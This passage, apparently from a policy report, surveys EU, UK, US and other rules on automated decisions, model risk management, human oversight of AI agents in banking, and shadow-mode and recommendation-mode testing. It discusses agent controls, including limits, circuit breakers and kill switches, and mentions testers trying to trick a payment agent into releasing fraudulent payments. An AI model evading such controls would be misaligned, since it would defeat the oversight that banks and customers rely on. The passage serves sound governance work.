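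The European Parliament also has to agree, and it is further behind. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR, according to *Data Privacy Ranking*, from the advocacy site GDPR-OMNIBUS. In June the civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely preserved an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But the Parliament had still not adopted a position in late October, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The same article reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, while the centre-left has pushed to keep the present ones and far-right groups increasingly oppose the proposals. Negotiations with the Council can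 start only after the Parliament has settled its position. Until they produce a law, the original Article 22 and the two judgments remain in force.

### The AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates how companies build and run automated systems, rather than the individual decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. Its strictest duties for lawful systems apply to "high-risk" uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness and setting their credit scores.

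A system on the list is normally exempt from those duties if it only does preparatory work and poses no significant risk. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, meaning that they use personal data to evaluate things such as someone's financial situation, as credit scoring does. The duties therefore apply even to a bank that uses its model only to advise loan officers, regardless of how often they follow the advice.

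Article 14 requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and to stop the system. The design must help them stay aware of automation bias. Another provision requires the bank using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

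None of this requires a lender to have a person approve each loan. Article 14 of the AI Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features. A lender could satisfy Article 14 with staff on the loop, but it would still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR for each automatic refusal, because the AI Act does not replace the GDPR.

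The credit-scoring category explicitly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The list also omits intrusion detection on company networks, so software that isolates laptops would usually fall outside these duties too. The fraud exception is reasonable because banks have to act on fraud quickly, but it depends on the software's purpose and not on its effect on customers. A fraud filter like Bank of America's would therefore not count as high-risk, even though a wrongly frozen account can hurt someone more than a refused loan. European customers whose accounts were wrongly frozen would have to rely on the GDPR and banking law.

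The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them for credit scoring until 2 December 2027. The postponement is in the AI part of the same Omnibus package, which moved faster than the GDPR part. The EU adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Systems already in use when the duties start generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could therefore install a new scoring model in autumn 2027 and run it unchanged without meeting Article 14, although lenders usually have to update such models as their customers and the economy change.

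### The United Kingdom drops the prohibition

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but it has since loosened the limits on automatic decisions more than the Commission proposes to. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, in force since 5 February 2026. A British lender no longer has to fit an automatic refusal into one of three exceptions, but it needs a lawful ground for using the applicant's data, as it would for any other use. It must also tell the applicant about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

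The old restrictions now apply mainly to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The Act also created a simplified ground for using personal data for certain recognised purposes, including crime prevention, but a company that relies on this ground may not take a significant decision by automated means alone. A bank that wants software to freeze suspicious accounts without review therefore needs a different ground, which requires it to weigh its own interests against the customer's.

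Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but the government can specify by regulation what does and does not count.

A clerk who approves every recommendation would presumably fail this test, as she would under the EU's guidelines, but the legal consequences are milder in Britain. Her bank has made a permitted automatic decision and owes the customer the safeguards, whereas in the EU it may have broken the law by making the decision at all. British banks therefore have less reason to employ reviewers for show. A British applicant is also more likely to have a person look at her case only after it is refused, and only if she asks.

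### American law requires reasons

US federal law does not generally require a person to take part in a decision to refuse consumer credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rule, Regulation B, apply equally whether a loan officer or a program decides. The lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the result. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used.

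Regulation B requires the reasons in a lender's rejection notice to identify what counted against the applicant, such as her income or a recent missed payment. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or that it refused her under its internal standards, though these would be the easiest answers for an automated lender to give. This limits the choice of model, because a lender that can't work out why its software rejected someone can't lawfully send her the notice.

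American applicants get more information than EU applicants do without having to fight for it. In the EU, CK had to go to court for an explanation of a decision about a €10 phone contract. But an American who receives a clear reason and believes it is wrong has no general right under these laws to make a person at the bank reconsider the application.

A bank can still break federal law by relying on software alone where the law requires more, such as the investigations that Bank of America replaced with its filter.

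California's privacy regulator has issued more direct rules on automated decisions under the California Consumer Privacy Act. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover significant decisions, including whether to provide a loan or a bank account. A business must tell people beforehand that it uses automated decision-making, explain on request how it reached a decision about them, and generally let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision.

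The Californian rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and they are unusually concrete about what a reviewer must do. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A bank could turn these requirements into a checklist for its recommendation mode more easily than terms such as "solely" or "meaningful". However, the rules will cover little of many banks' lending, because the California Consumer Privacy Act exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers. The exemption depends on the data, so a bank still has to check which of its systems use information that is not exempt.

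## What financial and security supervisors expect of automated systems

A lender with a poor model can refuse the wrong people even if it explains every refusal and lets applicants appeal to a person. Financial supervisors therefore look at how a bank tests a system, who checks the tests, and whether staff can stop the system when it goes wrong. Few of their rules require a person to approve each decision, and some cybersecurity rules encourage automatic blocking.

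### Model risk management

Banks call the work of finding and containing bad models "model risk management." Two US supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), standardized it in April 2011 with a guidance letter, SR 11-7. SR 26-2 replaced that letter in April 2026, but the basic routine is the same. Banks test a model before using it, have someone other than its developers validate it, compare its outputs with what happened, and keep monitoring it.

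Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which borrowers will default. The developers train it on four-fifths of the loans from 2019 to 2022 and test it on the rest, to check that it has not memorised its training cases. They also test it on loans from 2023, because a model can fit the years it learned from and fail when interest rates rise. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls these out-of-sample and out-of-time tests.

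Validation normally comes before the model's first use. The validator questions the developers' choices and might notice, for example, that they trained the model only on people the bank had accepted, so it had little data on the kind of applicant the bank used to turn away. Both letters call for "effective challenge", meaning the critic needs expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get the model changed. If the bank urgently needs the model sooner, the new guidance suggests limiting its use or watching it more closely until the validation is done.

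Comparing the model's predictions with outcomes takes longer. Suppose the model gave 5,000 borrowers an average default probability of 2%. The bank expects 100 defaults and a year later counts 155. If borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation would be √(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 10, so an excess of 55 could hardly be chance. But borrowers don't default independently in a recession, when many lose their jobs at once. The bank has to work out whether the model is wrong or the year was unusually bad before it recalibrates or replaces the model.

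Monitoring repeats these checks while the model is in use. A bank learns about most card fraud within weeks, when customers complain, but it may wait years to learn whether a loan was sound. In the meantime, it can watch the model's inputs. If applicants suddenly have much lower incomes than the people in the training data, the bank has reason to doubt the model's predictions before anyone defaults.

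None of this requires a person to approve individual loans. A bank can apply the whole routine to a fully automated model, and should also apply it to one that only advises. The amount of work depends on the model's purpose and how much the bank relies on it for decisions. The Federal Reserve also regards using a model beyond its original purpose as an added risk that calls for further analysis, which matters when a bank wants to move from recommendations to automatic action. A fraud score accurate enough to decide which payments staff check first may be far too inaccurate to block payments. In the worked example, only 8% of the flags were right.

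### What SR 26-2 changed

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the new guidance together on 17 April 2026. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also be relevant to smaller banks with unusually many or complex models. SR 11-7 had called for a review of each model at least once a year, but SR 26-2 leaves the timing to the bank. It gives more weight to the rigour of a validation than to the validators' place in the organisation. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models.

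SR 11-7 was never a law either, but the agencies now state outright that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. An examiner who finds that a bank never compares its model's predictions with outcomes can therefore criticise it only if she can show that the omission led to such a violation or practice.

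The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell counts a narrower definition of "model" among the main changes. The new definition covers only complex quantitative methods and excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It might well have excluded Bank of America's fraud filter, which used three indicators, and would certainly have excluded Knight Capital's order router. Banks should still compare simple rules with outcomes, even when the definition excludes them. Bank of America, for example, could have found out how often its filter was wrong by investigating a random sample of the claims it had refused.

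SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks may still use them but remain responsible for controlling them, and each bank chooses suitable controls under its own risk management. The guidance therefore covers a conventional model that scores a payment for fraud, but not an agent that reads the score and decides whether to release the payment. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that bankers would have to work out how to handle agentic AI for themselves.

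The exclusion of agents left banks with the least advice about the software that can do the most without their involvement. There is still a case for waiting, since detailed guidance on agents could be out of date within months. The agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, and in November the OCC went further on its own.

### The OCC's framework for its examiners

The OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework that the agency published on 4 November 2026 to help its examiners evaluate how banks use "super intelligence" in normal business. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC took the term from a September 2026 executive order and applies it to everything previously called artificial intelligence. The framework is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems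 that SR 26-2 leaves out.

The OCC's supervisory framework for AI and autonomous agents creates no requirements for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it, as Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out. The framework mostly describes what a bank "may" do. Banks will still read it closely because it shows what an examiner is likely to ask.

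The framework has 16 components under six headings, which the OCC calls pillars. The table applies them to an invented agent that releases payments held for suspected fraud.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | The agent that releases held payments |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the bank permits the system to do | It may release payments of up to $500 to people the customer has paid before |
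| Risk | The consequences if it gets something wrong | A thief receives money that the bank may not recover |
| Control | Safeguards against wrong or unauthorised actions | It cannot release more than 50 payments an hour |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | The fraud team watches it, and a named executive answers for it |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and recovers | Staff can suspend it, take over its queue and compensate customers |
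| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Testers try to trick it into releasing fraudulent payments |

The other controls depend on the wording of the purpose. "Assists customers with held payments" would be useless, since almost anything the agent did could fit. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) quotes the OCC's suggestion that banks state the limits "in terms that can be tested". If the agent releases a $900 payment that exceeds its limit, the bank may treat this as a control failure even if the payment turns out to be honest. That is sensible, because the same flaw could later let the agent release a fraudulent payment.

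The OCC also recognises that a system can cause harm while still running normally. Knight's faulty server, for example, never crashed. A bank that monitors only whether its agent is running would miss this kind of failure. According to an article in the National Law Review, the safeguards the OCC describes for such failures include rate limits, restricted permissions and circuit breakers (automatic stops that trip when activity passes a limit).

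Testing an agent once before launch is not enough either, because the agent may respond differently to similar requests, and its behaviour can change when the bank rewrites its instructions or a supplier updates the underlying model. Steptoe notes that the OCC sees validation at a single point in time as potentially insufficient for such systems. For the agent in the table, the bank could keep a fixed set of old cases with known answers and rerun them after each update.

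### Why a simple payment agent can rank above a sophisticated drafting tool

The OCC uses four tiers to illustrate how controls might increase with risk. Tier 4, the lowest, covers tools under human control that expose no customer or financial data, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Tier 1, the most critical, covers systems that have significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances. Payment bots that act on their own and instant credit decisions belong in Tier 1, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), which relies on a law firm's analysis. The OCC does not require a scoring formula or set a fixed list of controls for the tiers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026).

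A system's tier rises with the harm it could do and the freedom it has, regardless of how advanced it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent allowed to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. Suppose a bank uses a few lines of code to pay any invoice whose number matches an order in its records. A criminal who obtained the order numbers could send false invoices and receive the money within minutes. By contrast, if the drafting tool invents a figure, an employee still has a chance to notice before sending the letter.

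The invoice program follows fixed rules, so it isn't a "model" under SR 26-2, yet it could rank near the top in the OCC's framework. The consequences of a system are a better guide to how much control it needs than whether it counts as a model.

A drafting tool can come to influence decisions it has no power to make. If a loan committee starts relying on its summaries without reading the applications, the tool affects who gets credit. Mayer Brown quotes the OCC as suggesting additional review before a system approved for internal research becomes "customer-facing or decision-relevant". Banks can easily miss this change because the software stays the same and only the way people use it changes.

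### Approval that amounts to a click

The OCC's classification takes human oversight into account, which gives a bank a reason to have a person approve the system's actions. If that person never rejects anything, the system looks less autonomous but is no safer. The OCC anticipated this problem. According to the National Law Review's summary, a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate an action and to reject, change or stop it, and an approval that is little more than a click will not necessarily count as meaningful oversight.

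A busy bank is most likely to fail the capacity condition. The bank in the worked example had 40 reviewers and 10,890 flagged payments a day. If the reviewers had to clear the whole queue in a 7.5-hour day, they could spend an average of 99 seconds on each payment. That might be enough time to compare the amount with the customer's recent purchases, but not to phone her. Greenberg Traurig reports that the OCC says high volumes of approvals may undermine oversight, as may monitoring that leaves too little time to intervene.

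The qualifications for reviewers in the OCC's framework resemble those in the European guidelines on Article 22, but the consequences of ignoring them differ. An EU bank may have made a prohibited decision if its staff simply click to approve a system's output without assessing it. An American bank breaks no rule by departing from the OCC's framework, although an examiner could use the same facts to argue that its existing controls are inadequate.

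### The Financial Stability Board: triggers and limits

The Financial Stability Board cannot bind banks either. Its draft of 10 June 2026, open for comment until 22 July, offers 12 sound practices for firms to choose from rather than an international standard. The tenth is to match human oversight to the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. The Board also asks firms to consider the danger of not adopting AI, since a bank without it may be worse at detecting fraud. A bank could therefore conclude that people should approve fewer decisions. The Board issued its final guidance in October.

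For AI agents, the Board's guidance covers limits on the value of transactions and risk-based triggers, which send only certain cases to a person for approval. A bank might let an agent pay regular suppliers without approval unless a supplier's account number has changed, a common sign of fraud. Reviewers can then focus on the cases where their attention is most useful. But somebody has to think of each trigger in advance, so a new type of fraud may not set one off.

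A value limit works even if nobody foresaw the error, but limiting each payment is not enough. An agent that may spend up to $500 at a time can lose $500,000 in a thousand payments, and most of Knight's orders were small too. The bank therefore also needs software that enforces a limit on the total per hour or per day.

The June draft compared AI agents with "synthetic employees", but the final version drops the comparison. It was somewhat useful because banks already know how to give a new clerk a spending limit and access to only the files she needs. But a clerk may worry about an odd instruction that an agent might follow, and a thousand copies of an agent can all make the same mistake, unlike a thousand clerks.

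### Trading algorithms in the EU

Some older rules are binding and more precise. Since January 2018, the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has set conditions for investment firms that let algorithms trade. Firms must test an algorithm in an environment separate from the live market, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise its deployment and any substantial update. Before launch, the firm must set limits on the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of trading venues it uses. The regulation calls this controlled deployment. This resembles a staged launch, but the regulation doesn't prescribe how fast a firm may raise the limits.

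Once the algorithm is trading, nobody has to approve its orders. Software must block or cancel orders outside set price ranges or above set sizes. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them. The firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue.

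The regulation lets software stop trading by itself and requires human approval mainly for overriding a safeguard. Before a firm can send an order that its controls have blocked, its risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. This works well in trading because a firm that misses a few trades usually loses little. Applying the same rule to customers' accounts would be much more dangerous, as Bank of America's account freezes showed.

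An order limit could have stopped Knight's faulty server within seconds. A kill function would also have helped, but it cancels only unexecuted orders, so Knight would still have had to sell the shares it had already bought.

### Transaction monitoring in New York

New York's Part 504, in force since 2017, covers software used to detect money laundering and payments to people under sanctions. It applies to institutions that the state supervises, such as New York-chartered banks and the New York branches of foreign banks, but not to national banks such as Bank of America. Covered institutions must test a monitoring program from end to end, before and after they introduce it. They must check that data from their other systems arrives correctly, because a detection rule can't flag transactions it never receives. They must also check that the rules work as intended and that the output makes sense.

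The institution must also document its thresholds and the assumptions behind them, keep analysing whether they are still suitable, and set out how staff investigate alerts and who decides what to do about them. Each year, its board or a senior officer must certify compliance. Whoever certifies has a reason to ask how the software works, which a general duty to have good controls may not give them.

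The state's original 2015 proposal went further and would have forbidden institutions to change their programs to make up for a lack of staff to review alerts. The final version dropped that ban and requires institutions to document weaknesses and their plans for correcting them. Bank of America's later "case load reduction" suggests the concern was justified. But an absolute ban would also have caused problems. A bank that replaces a poor rule with a better one may reduce both false alarms and its reviewers' work, and an examiner would have to decide which was the real reason for the change.

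### Singapore's proposed guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and AI agents. Each firm would keep an inventory of its AI systems and judge the importance of each by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. More important systems would need stronger controls, including on testing, human oversight and changes. Firms would have 12 months to adapt once the guidelines were final.

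A firm needs an inventory because it can't supervise an agent it has forgotten about, and suppliers increasingly add AI to products that banks already own. Assessing reliance is more difficult. The assessment takes into account how much autonomy a system has and how far people are involved, so adding a reviewer could lower a system's rating, but this would be justified only if the reviewer caught errors.

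### Automatic blocking under cybersecurity rules

Three major sets of rules contain no general requirement for a human to approve the isolation of a machine by software, although security teams sometimes assume that regulation prevents them from automating this step. The rules limit such automation indirectly, by requiring organisations to control changes to their systems and keep their services running.

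The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. It explicitly allows firms to use automated mechanisms that isolate affected equipment during an attack, and it requires them to design their networks so that they can cut connections instantly to stop an attack from spreading. A rule that an analyst must approve every isolation would be hard to reconcile with these provisions.

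DORA requires firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their systems, including changes to security settings. A new rule that isolates any laptop contacting a certain kind of server would be such a change. Someone has to approve the rule, but the software can then apply it repeatedly without further approval. Similarly, analysts at the bank in the Financial Stability Board's case study approve fraud rules instead of individual payments.

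This makes the test before approval very important. A rule that would isolate three laptops a month is unlikely to cause trouble, but one that also matches the servers handling payments could leave customers unable to use the bank. DORA's continuity duties apply whether an attacker or the bank's own defence causes the outage. Frequent updates from security suppliers are harder to deal with, because a bank can't spend a week testing each new description of malware. It could install them on a few unimportant machines first and wait an hour, though the other machines would remain exposed during that time. Such a trial would probably have exposed the fault in McAfee's 2010 update.

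NIS2, the EU's broader cybersecurity directive, covers sectors such as energy, transport and health. For banks, DORA replaces it for most purposes. NIS2 requires organisations to handle incidents, maintain continuity and have their management approve and oversee security measures, but it doesn't require approval of each blocking action. Its implementing regulation for certain digital companies, such as cloud providers, calls for automated monitoring where feasible and requires them to minimise both false positives and false negatives. Meeting that second requirement takes better detection, or at least a deliberate choice of threshold.

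New York's Part 500, the state's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, requires them to filter web traffic and e-mail to block malicious content. The largest companies must also automatically prevent employees from choosing commonly used passwords. They need tools to detect unusual activity on their machines, unless their security chief approves an equivalent in writing. All companies must have plans for responding to incidents and continuing business, and must test them at least once a year. A company that isolates machines automatically would benefit from including a mistaken mass isolation in that test, to check whether staff can reconnect the machines when their own are also cut off.

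### AI in industrial control systems

The advice is more cautious for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and chemical plants. In December 2025 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published principles for using AI in these systems with partner agencies, including those of Australia, Britain, Canada and Germany. The agencies want people to remain responsible for safety, and advise that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions. Like the OCC's framework, the principles are not binding.

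A false positive can do more harm in an industrial plant than in an office. Wrongly isolating an office laptop is easy to undo, but cutting off a controller that regulates pressure in a tank could leave the operators unable to see or correct a dangerous rise, and the tank could burst before anyone switches the controller back on.

The agencies therefore suggest designs that limit the equipment a wrong output can affect. A plant can send copies of its sensor readings to an AI system without giving that system a permanent connection back into the controls. The AI can then warn that a pump is likely to fail, and an operator decides whether to shut it down. Where a plant does let AI influence the equipment, it should be able to bypass the AI and return to conventional or manual control. Manual control requires operators who still know how to run the plant by hand, so the agencies warn against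 letting those skills decline.

This advice does not oppose automatic action in general. Industrial plants have long had safety systems that automatically shut down a process when pressure or temperature passes a fixed limit, because an operator might react too late. Engineers can analyse such a system in advance and test it against known conditions, but they cannot yet offer the same assurance for a language model, whose answer may change with the wording of its input.

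## Shadow mode and recommendation mode: systems that do not act

A bank or security team can watch how a system performs on live cases before letting it act, even when nobody can analyse it fully in advance. Shadow mode tests only the system's decisions, while recommendation mode also tests whether people can work with it.

### Shadow mode, step by step

Suppose the bank with 40 fraud reviewers holds each flagged payment until a reviewer has decided on it, and has bought a system that could make those decisions instead. The reviewers can examine 3,600 flagged payments a day.

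The bank starts by sending the system a copy of every case the reviewers get. The copy must contain only what the bank knew when the case reached the reviewers. If it includes a later note that the customer reported the payment as fraud, the system will do very well in the test but fail in use. This is a good reason to test on live cases rather than old ones, whose records staff have often updated.

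The system then produces a decision for each payment. The bank stores it, with the time and the model's version, before anyone knows how the payment turned out. The bank should also decide in advance what result it would accept. The Financial Stability Board prefers performance thresholds that a firm sets before it sees any outputs, since a firm can easily find reasons to accept a result afterwards.

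Meanwhile the reviewers decide the same payments without seeing the system's decisions. One day's comparison, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| | Reviewers released | Reviewers refused |
|---|---|---|
| System would have released | 3,180 | 80 |
| System would have refused | 120 | 220 |

The system's decisions match the reviewers' on 3,400 of the 3,600 payments, or 94%. This is only slightly better than releasing every flagged payment, which would match their decisions 92% of the time because most flagged payments are legitimate.

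Over the following weeks, customers report fraud in 30 of the 120 payments that only the system would have refused. The system would have stopped those 30 frauds, but it would also have turned away 90 honest customers. The bank learns of another 20 frauds among the 3,180 payments that both the reviewers and the system would have released. It has no outcome for the 80 payments that only the reviewers refused, because those payments never went through, but it could phone the customers and ask about them.

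Finally, staff read the disagreements. They might find that 50 of the 90 honest customers had just bought a new phone, and that the system wasn't receiving the records showing that the bank had verified it. The bank can fix a missing data feed quickly, but staff would not have found the problem from the accuracy figures alone. Staff should also check some of the cases where the system and the reviewers agreed, because a system trained on the reviewers' past decisions may miss the same things they do.

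The comparison works only if the reviewers can't see what the system decided, and people don't always use "shadow mode" that strictly. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations (2026)*, a proposed framework for evaluating AI tools in security teams, places a "shadow-mode" pilot before limited production. Its measures for the pilot include how much time analysts save. Analysts can hardly save time with a tool unless they see its output, so this pilot is closer to recommendation mode. Buyers told that a product passed a shadow-mode trial should ask whether staff could see its output during the trial.

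A large bank sees enough fraud to learn a lot from a month in shadow mode. A security team may have two serious intrusions a year, so a month will probably show only how many false alarms a new detector raises. To find out what the detector misses, the team has to stage attacks or replay recorded ones.

### Security tools that watch without blocking

Many security products have a mode like this built in. An intrusion detection system typically receives a copy of the network's traffic and raises alerts, while an intrusion prevention system sits in the path of the traffic and can drop it. The same software can often do both jobs, so a team can run it as a detector for a few weeks, remove the rules that match harmless traffic, and then let it block. Snort, a widely used open-source program, also has an intermediate mode in which it sits in the path but only logs what it would have dropped.

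Web application firewalls, which filter the requests that reach a website, offer the same choice for individual rules. In Amazon's version, an administrator can set a rule to "count", which counts matching requests without blocking them. Suppose a rule meant to catch attacks on a database matches 4,000 requests in a day, and 3,900 of them come from the company's own booking form. The administrator can rewrite the rule before it blocks any customers.

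Companies can also test rules about who may log in. Microsoft's Entra, which manages employees' accounts, has a report-only setting for access policies. If a company wants staff to sign in only from laptops it manages, the log shows whom the policy would have locked out. A trial that includes the last day of a month might reveal a payroll contractor who uses her own machine on that day each month. Users may still notice a report-only policy, because Microsoft warns that one requiring managed devices can prompt people on Apple and Android devices to choose a security certificate.

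### Challenger models in lending

Lenders call the model in use the champion and a model they test against it the challenger. A challenger may be a new model or the old one retrained on recent data. The Financial Stability Board lists challengers among the controls that can compensate when nobody can fully explain a model. Staff can at least use large disagreements between two models to choose which cases to look at.

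Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The champion approves 800 of them, and the lender follows its decisions. The challenger would also have approved 800, but it would have replaced 50 of the people the champion approved with 50 it refused. Two years later, 10 of the 50 borrowers the challenger would have refused have defaulted, a rate of 20%, against 4% for the other borrowers. This shows that the challenger is good at identifying risky borrowers among those the champion approves. The lender can't tell whether the challenger also finds good borrowers whom the champion misses, because it never lent to the 50 people only the challenger would have approved. To find out, it would have to lend to some of them as an experiment.

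The Financial Stability Board describes a large bank that expected a machine-learning model to perform better than the simpler model in its trading business. Tests during development showed that the new model was not consistently better and that its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

Once staff start acting on a model's warnings, it becomes harder to tell how good the warnings are. In another of the Board's cases, a regional bank used a model to spot small businesses heading for trouble. In 2022 the model identified over 95% of the loans that went bad, at least three months before the businesses had difficulty repaying. The bank contacted borrowers at risk, and over 80% of those it identified avoided default. The Board attributes this to early help, which may well explain some of it, but the 80% also includes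 businesses that were never going to default. If the bank had first run the model in shadow mode, it could have seen how many of the flagged businesses failed without extra help. However, it could not have acted on warnings that might have saved some of them.

### What shadow mode cannot show

Shadow mode does not show how customers would react to a system's decisions, because the system never acts on them. A customer whose payment is declined might try again, use another card, phone the bank or leave for a competitor, but the log records only that the system would have declined the payment. A bank could learn from shadow mode that a model would decline 10,000 payments a day and still not know how many phone calls to expect.

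Criminals also adapt to whichever system is blocking their payments, which during the trial is the old one. If the new system starts to decline night-time payments above £300, they can try £290 in the afternoon. It may therefore stop a smaller share of fraud once it acts than it flagged in shadow mode.

Staff are also unaffected, so the trial gives no indication of whether reviewers will trust the system too much or ignore it.

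Shadow mode can make a system look more disruptive than it would be. Suppose a detector flags a compromised laptop. Nobody isolates the laptop, so the intruder moves on to six other machines, and the detector flags those too. The log now shows seven isolations, although isolating the first laptop might have been enough. The team also has to test separately whether the isolation command works and how long staff would need to reconnect a machine the system isolated by mistake, because shadow mode tests neither.

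### The Cloudflare outage of 2 July 2019

A system that takes no action can still do damage, because it still has to run. Cloudflare operates servers that sit between websites and their visitors, and it offers a web application firewall with rules written by its own engineers. On 2 July 2019 it deployed a new rule in "simulate" mode, which checks real traffic without blocking it so that engineers can measure the rule's false positives and false negatives. The rule took many websites that used Cloudflare offline for 27 minutes. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019), written by the company's then chief technology officer, gives the fullest account.

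The rule looked for cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in web pages. Part of it searched, in effect, for any text, then any text again, then an equals sign, then any text. To check for a match, the software tries one way of dividing the text among these parts, then goes back and tries another if that fails. Matching "x=x" takes 23 steps. With 20 x's after the equals sign, the text is about seven times as long but takes 555 steps, about 24 times as many. On real web traffic, the full pattern used up all the available processing power.

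The rule went live at 13:42 UTC, and the first alarm came three minutes later. Processors that handled web traffic reached nearly 100% use around the world. Visitors saw error pages, and Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic. Some staff first suspected an attack. By 14:00 they had traced the problem to the firewall, and two minutes later somebody proposed switching it off worldwide. But staff couldn't log in to their control panel because it depended on Cloudflare products that were down. They switched the firewall off at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal by 14:09.

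The rule had not blocked anyone, so the outage involved no wrong decision about a visitor. Cloudflare had tested the rule before deployment, but only to check which requests it matched, not how much processing it needed. Weeks earlier, engineers trying to reduce the firewall's processor use had accidentally removed its safeguard against excessive use.

The failure was also large because of how Cloudflare distributed its rules. It released ordinary software in stages, first to a location that only its employees used, then to some non-paying customers, and then to three more test locations. Rules skipped these stages so that Cloudflare could respond quickly to new attacks, and a change usually reached every machine in under three seconds. This rule was not urgent. A small fraction of Cloudflare's traffic would have been more than enough to estimate its false positives, and the company could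 have found the fault while most websites stayed up. Cloudflare later decided to release rules in stages too, except in emergencies. Its engineers also inspected all 3,868 existing rules for similar patterns.

A detector running on separate machines with copied traffic would have overloaded only those machines. But that setup doesn't show whether the live machines can handle the extra work. A cautious team can test the rule on separate machines first, then on a few live ones. A bank needs the same precaution when it tests a fraud model. If a payment has to wait for the new model's score, a slow model can delay customers at the till even though the bank ignores the score.

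### Recommendation mode, from the proposal to the record

After a satisfactory trial in shadow mode, an organisation can start showing the system's output to staff. If an employee's laptop is copying files to an unfamiliar server, for example, the system raises an alert and an analyst has to decide what to do.

A useful proposal names a precise action, such as "isolate this laptop until an analyst releases it". "Investigate suspicious activity" leaves most of the work to the analyst and is too vague for anyone to check later whether the advice was right.

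The analyst also needs evidence she can check: which program copied the files, where they went and how unusual that is for this employee. She should also see anything that points away from an attack, such as a backup planned for that evening. A well-written summary isn't enough, as a lending example from the Financial Stability Board shows. A bank introduced an assistant that extracts figures from small firms' financial documents and drafts the case for a loan. It cut the time needed to prepare a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes, and extracted the data with over 80% accuracy. If that percentage counts individual figures, almost one in five could be wrong. The person approving the loan therefore needs the original document beside each figure, and checking it will use up some of the time saved.

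Besides approving or rejecting a proposal, the reviewer should be able to change it, ask for more evidence or pass the case to someone more senior. If an AI agent proposes isolating three laptops and the evidence convinces her about only one, approving the proposal would cut off two colleagues without good reason, and rejecting it would leave an intruder connected.

Some proposals will get no answer because the analyst is busy or asleep, so somebody has to decide in advance what happens then. The proposal could lapse, which is tolerable for a minor warning, but an intruder can keep working while the proposal sits in the queue. It could pass to another person, which helps only if that person is available. Or the action could go ahead without approval. This is probably the best choice for a single laptop at night, since a mistake is easy to undo, but calling a manager would be safer for a server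 that processes payments.

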